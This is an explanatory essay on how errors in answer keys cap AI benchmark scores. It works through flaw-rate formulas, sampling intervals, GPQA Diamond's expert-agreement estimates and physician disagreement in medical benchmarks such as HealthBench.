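# Estimating how many questions in an expert-written AI benchmark are wrong

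## What an error ceiling is and how it limits a score

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, that researchers use to compare models and track progress over time. Each item has an answer key, which is the correct answer or, for programming tasks, a set of tests. A model's score is the share of items on which its output agrees with the key. Specialists write the hardest benchmarks, with questions that few other people can answer.

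Specialists also make mistakes. When the answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly loses the point, so even a perfect solver can expect to score below 100%. The highest score it can expect is the benchmark's error ceiling. The ceiling matters most when scores stop rising. A plateau at 92% may mean that models answer every valid question correctly, or that they still get about one valid question in twelve wrong.

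### Writing, scoring and three ways to go wrong

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure on an unusually large scale. The benchmark (HLE) has 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects. Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and holders of graduate degrees, submitted questions, each with an answer and a written rationale. About a quarter of the questions are multiple-choice, and the rest ask for a short exact answer. Several leading models tried each question before any human reviewer saw it, and the organisers rejected it if the models answered correctly. More than 70,000 attempts left about 13,000 questions that the models had failed. Reviewers with graduate degrees then helped the writers improve these questions, and organisers and expert reviewers chose the final set. For scoring, another language model compares each final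 answer with the key and accepts equivalent forms, such as a fraction and its decimal.

Errors can enter through the writer's answer, the wording of the question or the comparison of a model's answer with the key. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an example of a wrong key from SVAMP, a set of elementary arithmetic problems. The problem states that someone has 14 bags of cookies, 28 cookies and 86 candies, then asks for the number of bags. The key is 2, but the correct answer is 14.

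Other items have more than one defensible answer. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 school and professional subjects, has clinical questions about what is "second most common". *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the ranking varies with the place and the year. A mathematics question in MMLU omits the equations that define its curve, so nothing in the text rules out any option.

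Faulty grading is harder to spot, because a reviewer has to read the models' answers as well as the question and the key. In GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, one item asks for the total price of some popsicles and ice cream bars. The automatic grader that Truong and colleagues examined accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". They found about 30 flawed items among the first 100 in GSM8K, and 93% of those were grading faults. With a better grader, the same questions and keys would have had a flaw rate closer to 2%, so a benchmark's flaw rate depends on its grader as well as its questions and keys.

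Systematic counts of such flaws began with older kinds of test. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten common image, text and audio sets, then had five paid online workers judge each flagged example, or a sample of them for the two largest sets. About half of the flagged labels were wrong, which gave an average error rate of at least 3.3%. This figure is a minimum because the algorithm missed some errors. When experts also checked ImageNet pictures it had not flagged, they judged 16% of those mislabelled, and the estimate for ImageNet rose from 6% to about 20%. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) did similar work on a language model benchmark and produced MMLU-Redux. Fourteen experts re-annotated 5,700 MMLU questions, 100 from each subject,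 and estimated that 6.49% of the whole test is flawed. In virology, they found errors in 57 of the 100 questions. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traces mistakes from GSM8K and from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, into later benchmarks whose makers had assumed the source labels were correct.

### The score and the ceiling

Three quantities fix the expected score. The flaw rate ρ is the share of items that are flawed (Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, use the same symbol). The solver's accuracy on sound items is q. Its match rate g is how often it gives the keyed answer on flawed items. In a benchmark of N items, the (1 − ρ)N sound ones bring in (1 − ρ)Nq points on average, and the ρN flawed ones bring in ρNg. Adding the two and dividing by N gives the score:

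s = (1 − ρ)q + ρg

A perfect solver answers every sound item correctly, so q = 1, and the ceiling is

1 − ρ + ρg = 1 − ρ(1 − g).

Suppose 8% of the items are flawed and the match rate is 25%. The ceiling is then 1 − 0.08 × 0.75 = 0.94. Out of a hundred items, the solver gets credit for the 92 sound ones and two of the eight flawed ones.

A match rate of 25% arises more naturally from a mix of two kinds of flaw than from blind guessing among four options. Where the key is wrong, a perfect solver never matches it, so g is zero. Where two answers are equally defensible and the key lists one of them, the solver matches about half the time. With four flawed items of each kind, the solver matches about two of the eight. The ceiling depends on this mix as well as on the number of flawed items. It would drop to 92% if all eight had wrong keys and rise to 96% if all eight had two defensible answers.

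### Scoring above 1 − ρ

A solver can score above 1 − ρ if it matches more flawed keys than it misses sound items, which happens when ρg is larger than (1 − ρ)(1 − q). With a flaw rate of 8% again, 99% accuracy on sound items and a match rate of 50%, the score is 95.1%, about three points above 1 − ρ. A score above 1 − ρ therefore doesn't prove that an audit found too many flaws.

Something like this seems to have happened on several older benchmarks. Vendrow and colleagues cleaned samples from fifteen of them and found that in GSM8K, SVAMP and two others, the share of flawed items exceeded leading models' reported error rate. For GSM8K, they removed 26 of 300 questions and corrected the answer key for one more, a total of 9%, while leading models at the time scored about 95%. Even if those models had answered every sound item correctly, they would have needed another four percentage points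 from the flawed items, so g was at least 4/9, or 44%. This bound depends on the count of flawed items, and it falls to zero if we use the 5% error share given for GSM8K in the same paper's introduction.

A model may agree with a wrong key because it has picked up the habits of the people who wrote the labels, or because it has seen the test. Northcutt and colleagues found evidence of the first when they ranked 34 image classifiers on the ImageNet pictures whose labels they could correct. NASNet, a large model, came first under the original labels and 29th under the corrected ones, while the small ResNet-18 went from last place to first. In professional law and formal logic, Gema and colleagues found that models matched the keys of flawed items about as often as those of sound items, or more often, and they suggest memorisation as the reason. That is plausible, but many of those law questions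 fail to specify that US law applies, and a model that answers according to US law will reach the key without having seen it.

g depends on both the solver and the benchmark, so two models that are equally good on sound items can have different ceilings. A model that has memorised every answer in the key has no ceiling.

### Why a score cannot reveal the flaw rate

The formula has one known quantity, s, and three unknown ones. Many combinations fit any given score, and some of them have opposite meanings. Here are two ways for a model to score 91% on a hundred items, with a match rate of 25% in both:

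| | Sound items | Answered correctly | Flawed items | Keys matched | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 12%, q = 100% | 88 | 88 | 12 | 3 | 91% |
| ρ = 4%, q = 93.75% | 96 | 90 | 4 | 1 | 91% |

With a flaw rate of 12%, the benchmark is saturated, meaning that models miss few sound questions and the remaining differences in score are a poor measure of ability. With a flaw rate of 4%, the model fails on one sound question in sixteen, and a better model could gain six points. Testing more models does not by itself determine the flaw rate, because each model adds one score but two unknowns, its own q and g. Ten models give ten equations in twenty-one unknowns, including the flaw rate.

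Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) encountered this gap in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, where they studied 60 language-model benchmarks and judged nearly half of them saturated. They call a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and score close to the benchmark's ceiling. If only the first condition holds, the benchmark has stagnated but is not saturated. They acknowledge that reliable estimates of ceilings are rarely available, so they use the best score so far in place of the ceiling. By that measure, the two rows of the table look identical.

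An outside estimate of ρ narrows the possible range of q, the model's accuracy on sound items. Since g lies between 0 and 1, q must lie between (s − ρ)/(1 − ρ) and s/(1 − ρ). For example, *TamilEOT* (2026) is a dataset for detecting when a speaker on the telephone has finished a turn. Its labels are 99.3% accurate on the 62.3% of test clips where two sources of labels agree and 93.5% accurate on the rest, which averages to 97.1%. The best model scores 86.13%, so its accuracy on correctly labelled clips is between 85.7% and 88.7%, and label errors cannot be what limits its performance. The calculation is much less informative near the ceiling. With a score of 91% and a known flaw rate of 12%, q could be anything from 90% to 100%. Telling saturation from a capability limit there requires knowing which items the model missed and whether those items were sound.

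People who check benchmarks item by item tend to find both flawed questions and real model failures. For most of the fifteen benchmarks that Vendrow and colleagues cleaned, flawed items accounted for more than half of the models' apparent failures. Yet no model of early 2025 reached 100% on most of the cleaned versions. For example, when asked which of two events came second, several models named the earlier one more than 85% of the time. Researchers had mostly dismissed the last few missing points as label noise, but some reflected real failures. Even an item that every model misses may not be flawed. *MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) collected 23,250 questions about images and found 695 that twelve models all failed. Human checking confirmed defects in 27.8% of these, far more than one would expect in an ordinary sample, but still a minority.

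### Sampling error

Experts' time is expensive, so most audits examine a random sample. Suppose reviewers check 100 items and find eight flawed. The textbook standard error is √(0.08 × 0.92/100), or 2.7 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of 2.7% to 13.3%. That interval is somewhat too narrow. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small benchmarks and found that with 100 items the nominal 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The formula is least accurate near 0% and 100%, and flaw rates are usually near 0%. If an audit finds no flaws, the textbook interval is 0% to 0%, which wrongly rules out any flaws in the rest of the benchmark.

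Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, an older formula that works better for small samples. For eight flaws in 100 items, the Wilson interval runs from 4.1% to 15.0%. With a match rate of 25%, this puts the ceiling between about 89% and 97%. An audit of this size could barely distinguish the two cases in the table above, since its interval includes 12% and only just excludes 4%. Even an audit that finds no flaws in 100 items is compatible with a flaw rate of 3.7%. Reviewers would have to check roughly 700 items to estimate a flaw rate of about 8% to within two percentage points.

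These intervals account only for sampling error. They assume that the reviewers are right, which is a large assumption. The accuracy figure for *TamilEOT* is based on 197 clips and one human listener, and three of that listener's verdicts proved wrong on a second hearing.

Model scores have sampling error too. GPQA Diamond, a widely used set of graduate-level science questions, has 198 questions, so a one-point lead amounts to about two questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible questions. Under that assumption, a score of 90% on 198 questions has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1/198), or about 2.1 points, and a 95% interval of roughly four points either way.

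Miller recommends comparing two models item by item. This is more sensitive because it removes the effect of item difficulty, which both models share, but it still cannot establish that a one-point lead reflects a real difference in ability. In the case most favourable to the leading model, it correctly answers two items that the other misses, and the other answers none that the leader misses. If the models were equally able, the same model would get both of those items half the time. The leader would need six such items, with none going to the other model, before chance became an unlikely explanation (about 3%). That is a lead of three points.

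Every model answers the same 198 questions, so the choice of questions adds no uncertainty to the claim that one model got two more of them right. It does add uncertainty to the claim that the model is better at science, which covers more than these questions. Even on the fixed set, scores vary from run to run when models sample their answers at random. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing models, reports that one model's score can differ between runs by more than the published gap between two models. Flawed questions add to the doubt. If 8% are flawed, that is about 16 of the 198, and a model can gain a one-point lead by matching two more wrong answer keys than its rival.

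### Why harder questions made keys harder to check

By early 2025, leading models scored above 90% on MMLU, and benchmark makers turned to questions that fewer people could answer. This made errors harder to catch. The MMLU-Redux annotators checked questions against their original sources where they could find them, and some errors turned out to be copying mistakes. HLE requires original questions that a quick search can't answer, so there is often no source to check. Few people can work out the answers themselves, and they may need a long time for each question.

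Models also became less useful for finding flawed questions. Vendrow and colleagues found flaws with less work by inspecting only the questions that at least one leading model had missed, which is a short list on an easy benchmark. But when HLE came out, OpenAI's o1 scored 8%, so reviewers following the same rule would have had to inspect at least 92% of the questions.

Selecting questions for difficulty also concentrates errors. If 30 of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong answer keys and models can solve 80% of the sound ones, a filter that discards every question the models appear to answer correctly removes 776 sound questions and leaves 194. It removes a wrong-keyed question only if a model repeats the writer's mistake, because any other answer, including the right one, is marked wrong. If none of the 30 are removed, the share of wrong keys rises from 3% to 13%, and reviewers have to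 find them among 224 questions that no model appeared able to answer.

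## GPQA: expert agreement as an estimate of the ceiling

When nobody can look up the answer to a question, a second expert can try to answer it without seeing the answer key. If the two answers match, the key is probably right. The share of matches over a whole benchmark is its expert agreement rate. The GPQA paper reports this rate for its graduate-level science questions, and one of its authors later proposed using it to estimate the error ceiling. The estimate is accurate only if experts disagree with a key mainly because it is wrong, and seldom agree with a wrong key.

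### Writing and checking the questions

David Rein, Betty Li Hou and colleagues released GPQA, short for "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A", in November 2023. Its four-option multiple-choice questions cover biology, physics and chemistry. The team wanted them for experiments on how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do, so each question needed an answer that specialists could agree on but that a capable outsider could not find online.

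The team paid specialists to write questions and to answer one another's. After an expert wrote a question, a validator from the same field tried to answer it and gave comments, and the writer could then revise it. A second validator also answered the question. Three skilled people from outside the field tried each question too, with unrestricted web access. Over the whole collection, the validators chose the answer marked correct 65% of the time and the outsiders 34%. Blind guessing would score 25%.

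*Can Good Benchmarks Contain Mistakes?*, an undated post by one of GPQA's makers on the website of New York University's Alignment Research Group, puts the cost of this work at about $120,000, not counting the author's own salary. The experts earned almost $100 an hour on average. The post roughly allows 30 minutes for writing a question, 15 minutes for each of the two validators and 20 minutes for each of the three outsiders, for a total of two hours, or about $200, per question. The full collection has 546 questions, according to *What the hell Is GPQA, anyway?*, an introduction to the dataset, so this breakdown accounts for about $109,000 of the total.

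On these figures, half of the paid time went to showing that outsiders could not answer the questions, and only a quarter to checking that the answers were right. Outsiders actually spent more than 35 minutes on each question, partly because they could earn large bonuses for correct answers. A third 15-minute check by an expert would have added only about $25 per question. But experts are also hard to recruit. The NYU author found that people with the deepest expertise mostly have good jobs already and aren't looking for extra income.

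Most published GPQA scores refer to Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. A question qualified if both validators chose the keyed answer, or if one did and the other made a clear, demonstrable mistake. Qualifying also required that at most one of the three outsiders answered correctly, according to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*.

Many Diamond questions seem to have qualified through the allowance for demonstrable mistakes. LabIndex, an online index of benchmarks, gives the experts' accuracy on Diamond as 81.3%. If that figure covers both validators, about 74 of their 396 answers were wrong. At most one validator can have answered each Diamond question wrongly, so the 74 wrong answers were to 74 different questions, or 37% of the subset. For these questions, only one expert independently reached the writer's answer. The other accepted it afterwards, and experts who have just read a confident explanation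 may concede too easily.

### From 65% accuracy to a 74% ceiling

Suppose the validators give 1,000 answers, of which 650 match the key and 350 don't. GPQA's makers read the validators' responses and found that in 25% of disagreements with the question writer, the validator explicitly described a mistake of their own. Counting about 88 of the 350 as agreements for this reason gives 738 out of 1,000, or 74%.

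The NYU author treats the remaining 26% as an upper limit on the share of questions likely to contain mistakes, and 74% as an estimate of the accuracy ceiling. Until scores on the full collection reach 74%, a rising score means that models are getting better at science. Above 74%, models must be gaining points on questions where the experts did not agree, many of which are probably faulty. The author therefore interprets further gains as models getting better at predicting question writers' mistakes. The author argues that this skill is itself useful, since many kinds of work involve understanding other people's errors. On this view, mistakes in a benchmark reduce the useful range at the top of the scale, but lower scores remain meaningful.

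This reading assumes that models learn to answer the sound questions before they learn to match the faulty keys. Gema and colleagues' results on MMLU show that this order does not always hold. In professional law, models matched the flawed keys about as often as the sound ones. The reading also assumes that models do not make the same mistakes as the validators. If a writer, a validator and a model all make the same mistake, the question counts as an agreement, and the supposed ceiling includes the point the model gets for its wrong answer.

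The NYU author estimates that between 74% and 100% of Diamond questions are sound, and guesses that the share is near the top of that range, explicitly as an intuition. The selection rule would suggest that every question is sound, but a validator can choose the keyed option for a wrong reason. The only way the author could think of to measure such false agreements was to have writers and validators discuss every question together.

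The formula for a solver's score shows what the agreement rate measures. An expert is a solver too, with an accuracy qₑ on sound items and a match rate gₑ on flawed ones. The agreement rate is therefore

a = (1 − ρ)qₑ + ρgₑ,

where ρ is the flaw rate. Subtracting this from the ceiling, 1 − ρ(1 − g), leaves

ceiling − a = (1 − ρ)(1 − qₑ) + ρ(g − gₑ).

The term (1 − ρ)(1 − qₑ) is the share of questions that are sound but that the experts got wrong, and it pushes the agreement rate below the ceiling. The term ρ(g − gₑ) compares how often a perfect solver and the experts match the key on flawed questions. It is negative when the experts share the writers' misconceptions and a perfect solver does not, and then the agreement rate may be above the ceiling. The agreement rate equals the ceiling if experts never miss a sound question and match flawed keys exactly as often as a perfect solver would.

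The step from 65% to 74% removes only the mistakes that experts recognised and described. Any that they failed to notice, or noticed but left out of their comments, still count against the questions. If experts got about one sound question in five wrong and matched a quarter of the flawed keys, an agreement rate of 74% would fit a flaw rate of only 10%. The flaw rate could also exceed 26%. If experts answered every sound question correctly and matched a quarter of the flawed keys by luck, it would be 0.26/0.75, or 35%. Researchers who study disagreement often correct for such lucky matches, but the 74% includes them.

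### When experts share a mistake

Whether Diamond's selection rule removed most of the flawed questions depends on how often two experts match the same wrong key. If the 26% figure is accurate, so that 260 of 1,000 questions are flawed, and each validator independently matches a quarter of the flawed keys, both will match about 16 of the 260. To reach the observed 65% overall, validators must answer 79% of the sound questions correctly, so both get about 462 of the 740 right. Keeping only the questions on which both validators match the key would leave 478, about 3% of them flawed.

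The result is quite different if misconceptions are common. If each validator matches half of the flawed keys, still independently, the flaw rate after selection is 15%. If the second validator also repeats all of the first validator's matches on flawed questions, the rate is 26%, and selection has not lowered it at all. This calculation leaves out the allowance for demonstrable mistakes and the rule about outsiders, but it shows how little the selection procedure alone can establish. Experts in one field read the same textbooks, so they probably share some mistakes, but GPQA's makers did not measure the overlap.

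A question can also contain a mistake without making a perfect solver lose a point. The NYU post responded to public criticism of a physics question about Kraus operators, which describe how a noisy process changes a quantum state. The question wrongly attributes the operators to the state itself. One validator admitted to a careless mistake, accepted the writer's answer and praised the question, noting that a solver could find the right option by elimination. The other validator pointed out the faulty wording and suggested a correction, but writers could revise a question only once, after the first validator's comments, so the error remained.

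The author reports a wrong coefficient in the same question. A physicist who got in touch after the release could still tell that the keyed option was right, because it met general conditions that any correct answer must satisfy. If the other three options fail those conditions, the keyed option is the only defensible answer. A proofreader would count this question as containing a mistake, but it does not lower the ceiling. Estimates for GPQA may differ partly because reviewers count such questions differently.

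### When experts miss a sound question

A panel that had no part in choosing the questions provides evidence that experts often answer sound questions incorrectly. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* describes how the company recruited experts with PhDs to answer Diamond and compared them with its model o1, released in 2024. The experts scored just under 70% and o1 scored 78%, according to a news article quoted in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*.

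The panel's score is a new agreement rate for Diamond, and it is only about five points above the 65% that GPQA's own validators scored on the unfiltered collection. If most of the validators' disagreements had come from wrong answer keys, dropping the disputed questions should have raised the rate much more. The comparison is loose, since OpenAI's experts were different people and Diamond also excludes questions that outsiders found easy. Still, the simplest explanation is that these questions are hard and that specialists, even in the same subfield, know different things. The NYU author likewise warned that a fair part of the 35% would be validators' errors on good questions.

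Later model scores are strong evidence against the lower part of the range. On 22 October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a ranking by an independent testing company, placed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first, with 96.3%. (The same page gives 65% as the experts' accuracy on the 198 questions, but that figure belongs to the full collection.) If Diamond had a flaw rate of 26%, GPT-6 Astra would have to match the keys of about 44 out of 51 flawed questions. Unless it had memorised the answers, it is much more likely that most of the questions the experts missed were sound.

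An agreement rate is safest as a cautious estimate of the ceiling when experts find the questions easy. GPQA's questions were hard enough that the rate mostly measured how well the experts could answer them.

### Two later checks of Diamond

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reused the Diamond questions in *FindTheFlaws* to create pairs of correct and subtly wrong solutions, which would test how well models and people can spot errors in reasoning. They took each question writer's explanation, had GPT-4 rearrange it into numbered steps, and asked an expert whether the result had problems. Of their 20 experts, 17 had a PhD in a relevant field. Experts who felt unqualified to judge a question passed it to someone else.

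They marked seven of the 198 questions (3.5%) as unreliable because their experts disagreed with the original writers. For several of the seven, one of GPQA's own validators had already doubted the answer, which makes a real flaw more likely. Among the other 191 questions, experts accepted 143 solutions as free of problems and revised or rewrote 45. For the other three, they confirmed only that the rearranged version added no new errors, and did not judge whether the original solution was correct. Counting those three as flawed would raise the rate to 5%.

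The experts examined every question in Diamond, so these percentages have no sampling error, but they do depend on the experts' judgement. The experts could see the proposed solution. Following a worked solution is easier than producing one, but so is accepting a plausible wrong step, so this kind of review probably misses some flaws. The original writer may also have been right in some of the seven disputes.

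Another part of the same project gives mixed evidence on whether even a weak hint can affect an expert's answers. Recchia and colleagues had clinicians answer 319 medical questions without seeing the key. For the last 170, they mentioned that the model whose answers the clinicians were reading matched the key only 20% of the time. The one clinician who answered all 319 agreed with the key on 46% of the earlier questions and 58% of the later ones. The other clinicians, who split the set between them, stayed at 54%. The GPQA reviewers had much more than a hint.

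Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives a higher estimate. It reviewed questions that models tended to miss. According to LabIndex, Epoch estimated that about 8% of Diamond may be invalid and that at least 90% is valid. Elsewhere on the same page, LabIndex gives Epoch's range for invalid questions as 5–10% and the resulting ceiling as about 95%. These numbers are compatible if models' answers match the answer key on some of the invalid questions. For example, if 8% of questions are invalid and models match the key on 37.5% of those, the ceiling is 95%.

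A review of only the questions that models miss makes the estimate too low, because it cannot find flawed questions where the models' answers match the key. It also makes the estimate too high, because it concentrates on the questions that are hardest to judge, where a reviewer may mistake a difficult but correct answer for an error. Researchers have also flagged some GPQA questions using item response theory, which relates each question's results to the models' overall ability, but a flag is only a reason to check a question again.

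### What a score of 96.3% implies

GPT-6 Astra's score of 96.3% corresponds to about 191 correct answers and seven misses. If Epoch's 8% estimate is right, about 16 Diamond questions are flawed. Even if all seven misses are on flawed questions, the model matches the answer key on the other nine, which is more than half. If only four of the misses are on flawed questions, it matches the key on 12 of the 16. The table gives the lowest possible match rate on flawed questions for each estimate of the flaw rate, assuming the model answers every sound question correctly.

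| Estimate | Flaw rate | Flawed questions | Keys the model must match | Smallest match rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recchia and colleagues | 3.5% | 7 | 0 | 0% |
| Epoch AI, as LabIndex reports it | 8% | 16 | 9 | 56% |
| Upper end of the NYU range | 26% | 51 | 44 | 86% |

A solver that works everything out correctly and has no other information should match about half of the flawed keys at most, so a match rate of 56% is high. If its average match rate on flawed questions were 25%, the chance of matching nine or more out of 16 would be below 1%. If all 16 questions had two defensible answers, the chance would be about 40%, so an 8% flaw rate is still possible. But the score nearly rules out the combination of both 8% of the Diamond keys being plainly wrong and the model using only the science to answer.

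The help could come from several sources. A careful reader may be able to work out the intended answer to some questions despite their errors, as with the Kraus operators. Reviewers might call these questions invalid even though a perfect solver would be marked correct. A model may also have learned what examiners in a field usually have in mind, which is the skill the NYU author describes. Or it may have seen the answers, because GPQA has been public since 2023. Finally, several of the 16 questions may be sound, and the reviewers may have been wrong about them.

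*FindTheFlaws* counts seven unreliable questions. A model that answered the other 191 correctly and matched none of the seven keys would score 96.5%, within a fraction of a point of GPT-6 Astra's score. This does not show that GPT-6 Astra missed those seven questions, because it could have matched all seven disputed keys and missed seven sound questions instead.

This hardly matters any more for ranking models. On 1 September 2026, Vals AI had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first with 95.45%, or nine misses, and the next 16 models were within six questions of it. Many of these gaps are about as small as the differences between testers' results for the same model. Vals AI's result for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview is more than a point above the 94.1% that LabIndex lists from Artificial Analysis for June. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, Vals AI has the lower figure, at 94.4% against 95.3%. Vals AI has stopped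 running Diamond on new models because scores have saturated, and Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls GPQA "clearly saturated".

The score also limits how many sound questions the best model can be getting wrong. A model that misses seven questions in total answers at least 95% of the sound ones correctly, even if 26% of all the questions are flawed. The score alone doesn't show whether those seven misses are due to flawed questions or to the model's own errors.

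Finding out requires checking the individual questions. The seven questions from *FindTheFlaws*, Epoch's 16 or so and the seven the model missed make at most 30 different questions. Two new experts could spend two hours on each for about $12,000 at GPQA's rates, a tenth of the original budget. They would need to write down their own answers before seeing the key or the model's answer, then compare all three. If the seven questions the model missed were sound, the model would still have room to improve. If most of Epoch's 16 were sound, the 8% would be too high. The experts should also check a random sample of questions on which the models' answers match the key, because a list of disputed questions will never include a mistake that writers, validators and models all share.

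If the experts confirm that about 16 questions are flawed, researchers could then test why the model's answers match so many of the keys. They could remove the four options and ask the model to answer without them. A model that had found the intended option by elimination should then often answer differently, while one that had memorised the key could still reproduce it. Researchers could also correct the error so that a different option becomes right. A model that reasons about the question should switch to the new answer. If it keeps giving the old one, it has probably seen the key.

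## Medicine and emotion labels: when qualified people disagree

When a GPQA validator disagreed with a question writer, usually one of them had made a mistake. But in medicine and in judging what emotion a text expresses, two careful, competent people can still disagree. What their disagreement means for a benchmark's error ceiling depends on why they disagree.

### Slips, gaps and differences of judgment

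*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) reviews 132 publications on the quality of human-made labels, draws on interviews with ten researchers who produce them, and lists five sources of bad labels. Annotators may not follow the instructions, often because they are tired; the instructions may not cover a case; the item may lack the information needed to label it; the answer may depend on personal values or beliefs; or the annotator may be the wrong kind of judge, as when an AI system answers a survey about human preferences. Careless error, missing information and lasting differences of judgment matter most for benchmark questions.

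Careless errors tend to disappear when annotators check their answers again. In *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments, the annotators reviewed their own disagreements. They had initially given identical answers on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the label. After they corrected mistakes and counted different answers as agreement when both were correct, agreement was at least 72% for every label. Most of the remaining disagreements were subjective, and the annotators usually accepted the other person's reading as valid.

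Missing information is common in medical tests that once included pictures. A physician who reviewed samples for *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, found questions that depend on an absent photograph or refer to a missing summary. Grading instructions can also be incomplete. For *CG-Probes* (2026), two oncologists graded 200 patient questions and disagreed about 101 of them on one of three scales. In 100 of those cases, they disagreed over whether an urgent physical symptom makes a topic emotionally sensitive. Adding one rule to the instructions settled the question.

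More information does not remove a difference of judgment. *AcuityBench* (2026) tests how well models judge the urgency of a patient's condition. On the 20 cases that most divided its panel of physicians, another physician matched the panel's median answer only six times. The same physician chose a different urgency level from GPT-5.4 in ten cases, but in all ten rated the model's description of the uncertainty at least 4 out of 5. The physician and the model understood these cases similarly but disagreed about where one urgency level ends and the next begins.

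These causes affect the ceiling differently. A reviewer's mistake doesn't change whether the question is sound. A question with a missing photograph is flawed, but its writer can fix it. If experts still disagree when they have all the facts, the question has more than one defensible answer, and some good solvers will lose a point if the key lists only one.

### What a 60/40 split limits

Suppose 60% of qualified physicians would admit a certain patient to hospital and 40% would send the patient home. A solver that always answers "admit" matches a randomly chosen physician 60% of the time, and no other strategy does better. For example, a solver that randomly answers "admit" 60% of the time and "send home" otherwise would match 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52% of the time.

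Two randomly chosen physicians also agree with each other 52% of the time. A solver that always gives the majority answer therefore agrees with physicians more often than they agree among themselves. Agreement between people is thus not a ceiling for a model, although many researchers treat it as one, as *CG-Probes* does. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) tested this in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, using simulated annotators whose labels were partly random. They trained a simple model on 1,000 of these labels and compared it with both annotators on 100 new items. Over 100 runs, the model's average F1 (a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall) was 0.67 against the annotators, while the annotators scored 0.58 against each other. The model had learned the tendency behind the labels without each annotator's random variation. It could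 still fall below human agreement if it lacked information that the annotators used.

The 60% limit depends on who wrote the benchmark's fixed key. If one physician wrote the key for each of many such questions, the majority answer would match about 60% of the keys. A majority vote of three physicians would raise this only slightly, to 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or about 65%. With a very large panel, the key would almost always be "admit", and a solver could score close to 100% even though 40% of physicians disagreed with each answer. A high ceiling can therefore mean merely that the benchmark's makers consistently chose one side.

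### Cohen's kappa

Two people can agree often simply because they both give the same answer most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Suppose two doctors each judge the same 100 answers:

| | Doctor B accepts | Doctor B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor A accepts | 85 | 5 |
| Doctor A rejects | 5 | 5 |

They agree on 90 answers, so the observed agreement pₒ is 0.90. Each doctor accepts 90% of the answers. If they did so at random, they would both accept 0.9 × 0.9 of them and both reject 0.1 × 0.1, which gives a chance agreement pₑ of 0.82. Kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that they achieve:

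κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ) = (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance. If each doctor had accepted half of the answers, with the same ten disagreements, chance agreement would have been 0.50 and kappa 0.80.

In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians judged five models' answers to 200 questions. Pairs of physicians agreed 84.1% of the time on average, but the mean kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.61. Raw agreement and kappa differed most for two small models that seldom answered correctly, because physicians who reject nearly every answer will often agree by chance.

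Kappa does not measure whether the shared answer is right. If treatment guidelines changed last year and both doctors learned the old ones, they could agree on every question, with a kappa of 1, and be out of date on all of them. Harvey and colleagues give related examples, such as annotators who all misread an ambiguous instruction in the same way. Several of their interviewees knew this and still worked towards high agreement, because others would not accept their labels as valid without it.

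Disagreement doesn't show who is right. *Position* (2026), a critique of medical benchmarks, illustrates this with answers from GPT-4.1 and clinicians. The counts of agreements and disagreements are equally consistent with clinicians being right 87.6% of the time and the model 66.2%, or with the model being right every time and clinicians 78.5%.

### How often physicians agreed in HealthBench

OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025 to test models on conversations about health. Responses are too long and varied to check against a single correct answer, so physicians wrote lists of criteria that a good response should meet. HealthBench involved 262 physicians and has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a similar Chinese benchmark. GPT-4.1 grades each response by deciding whether it meets each criterion.

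To check this grader, OpenAI also collected verdicts from physicians. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these verdicts, from 186 physicians. Each case paired a model's response with one of 34 widely used criteria, and physicians recorded whether the response met it. Nearly all of the 29,511 cases had exactly two physician graders, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

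Agreement on 77.5% of cases is less impressive after a correction for chance. The physicians marked the criterion as met 77% of the time, so two physicians giving random verdicts at that rate would agree on 0.77² + 0.23², or 65%, of cases. If every case had two graders, kappa would be about 0.36.

GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with each other. Borgohain and Mariathas give a range of 55% to 75% for both comparisons. These figures are lower than 77.5%, probably because they use macro F1, which gives the less common "not met" verdicts as much weight as the "met" ones. They measure how well GPT-4.1 grades, not whether models give better medical advice than physicians. They also don't show that GPT-4.1 had reached the limit for a grader. As in the hospital example, a grader that always predicted the majority verdict would agree with individual physicians more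 often than they agree with each other.

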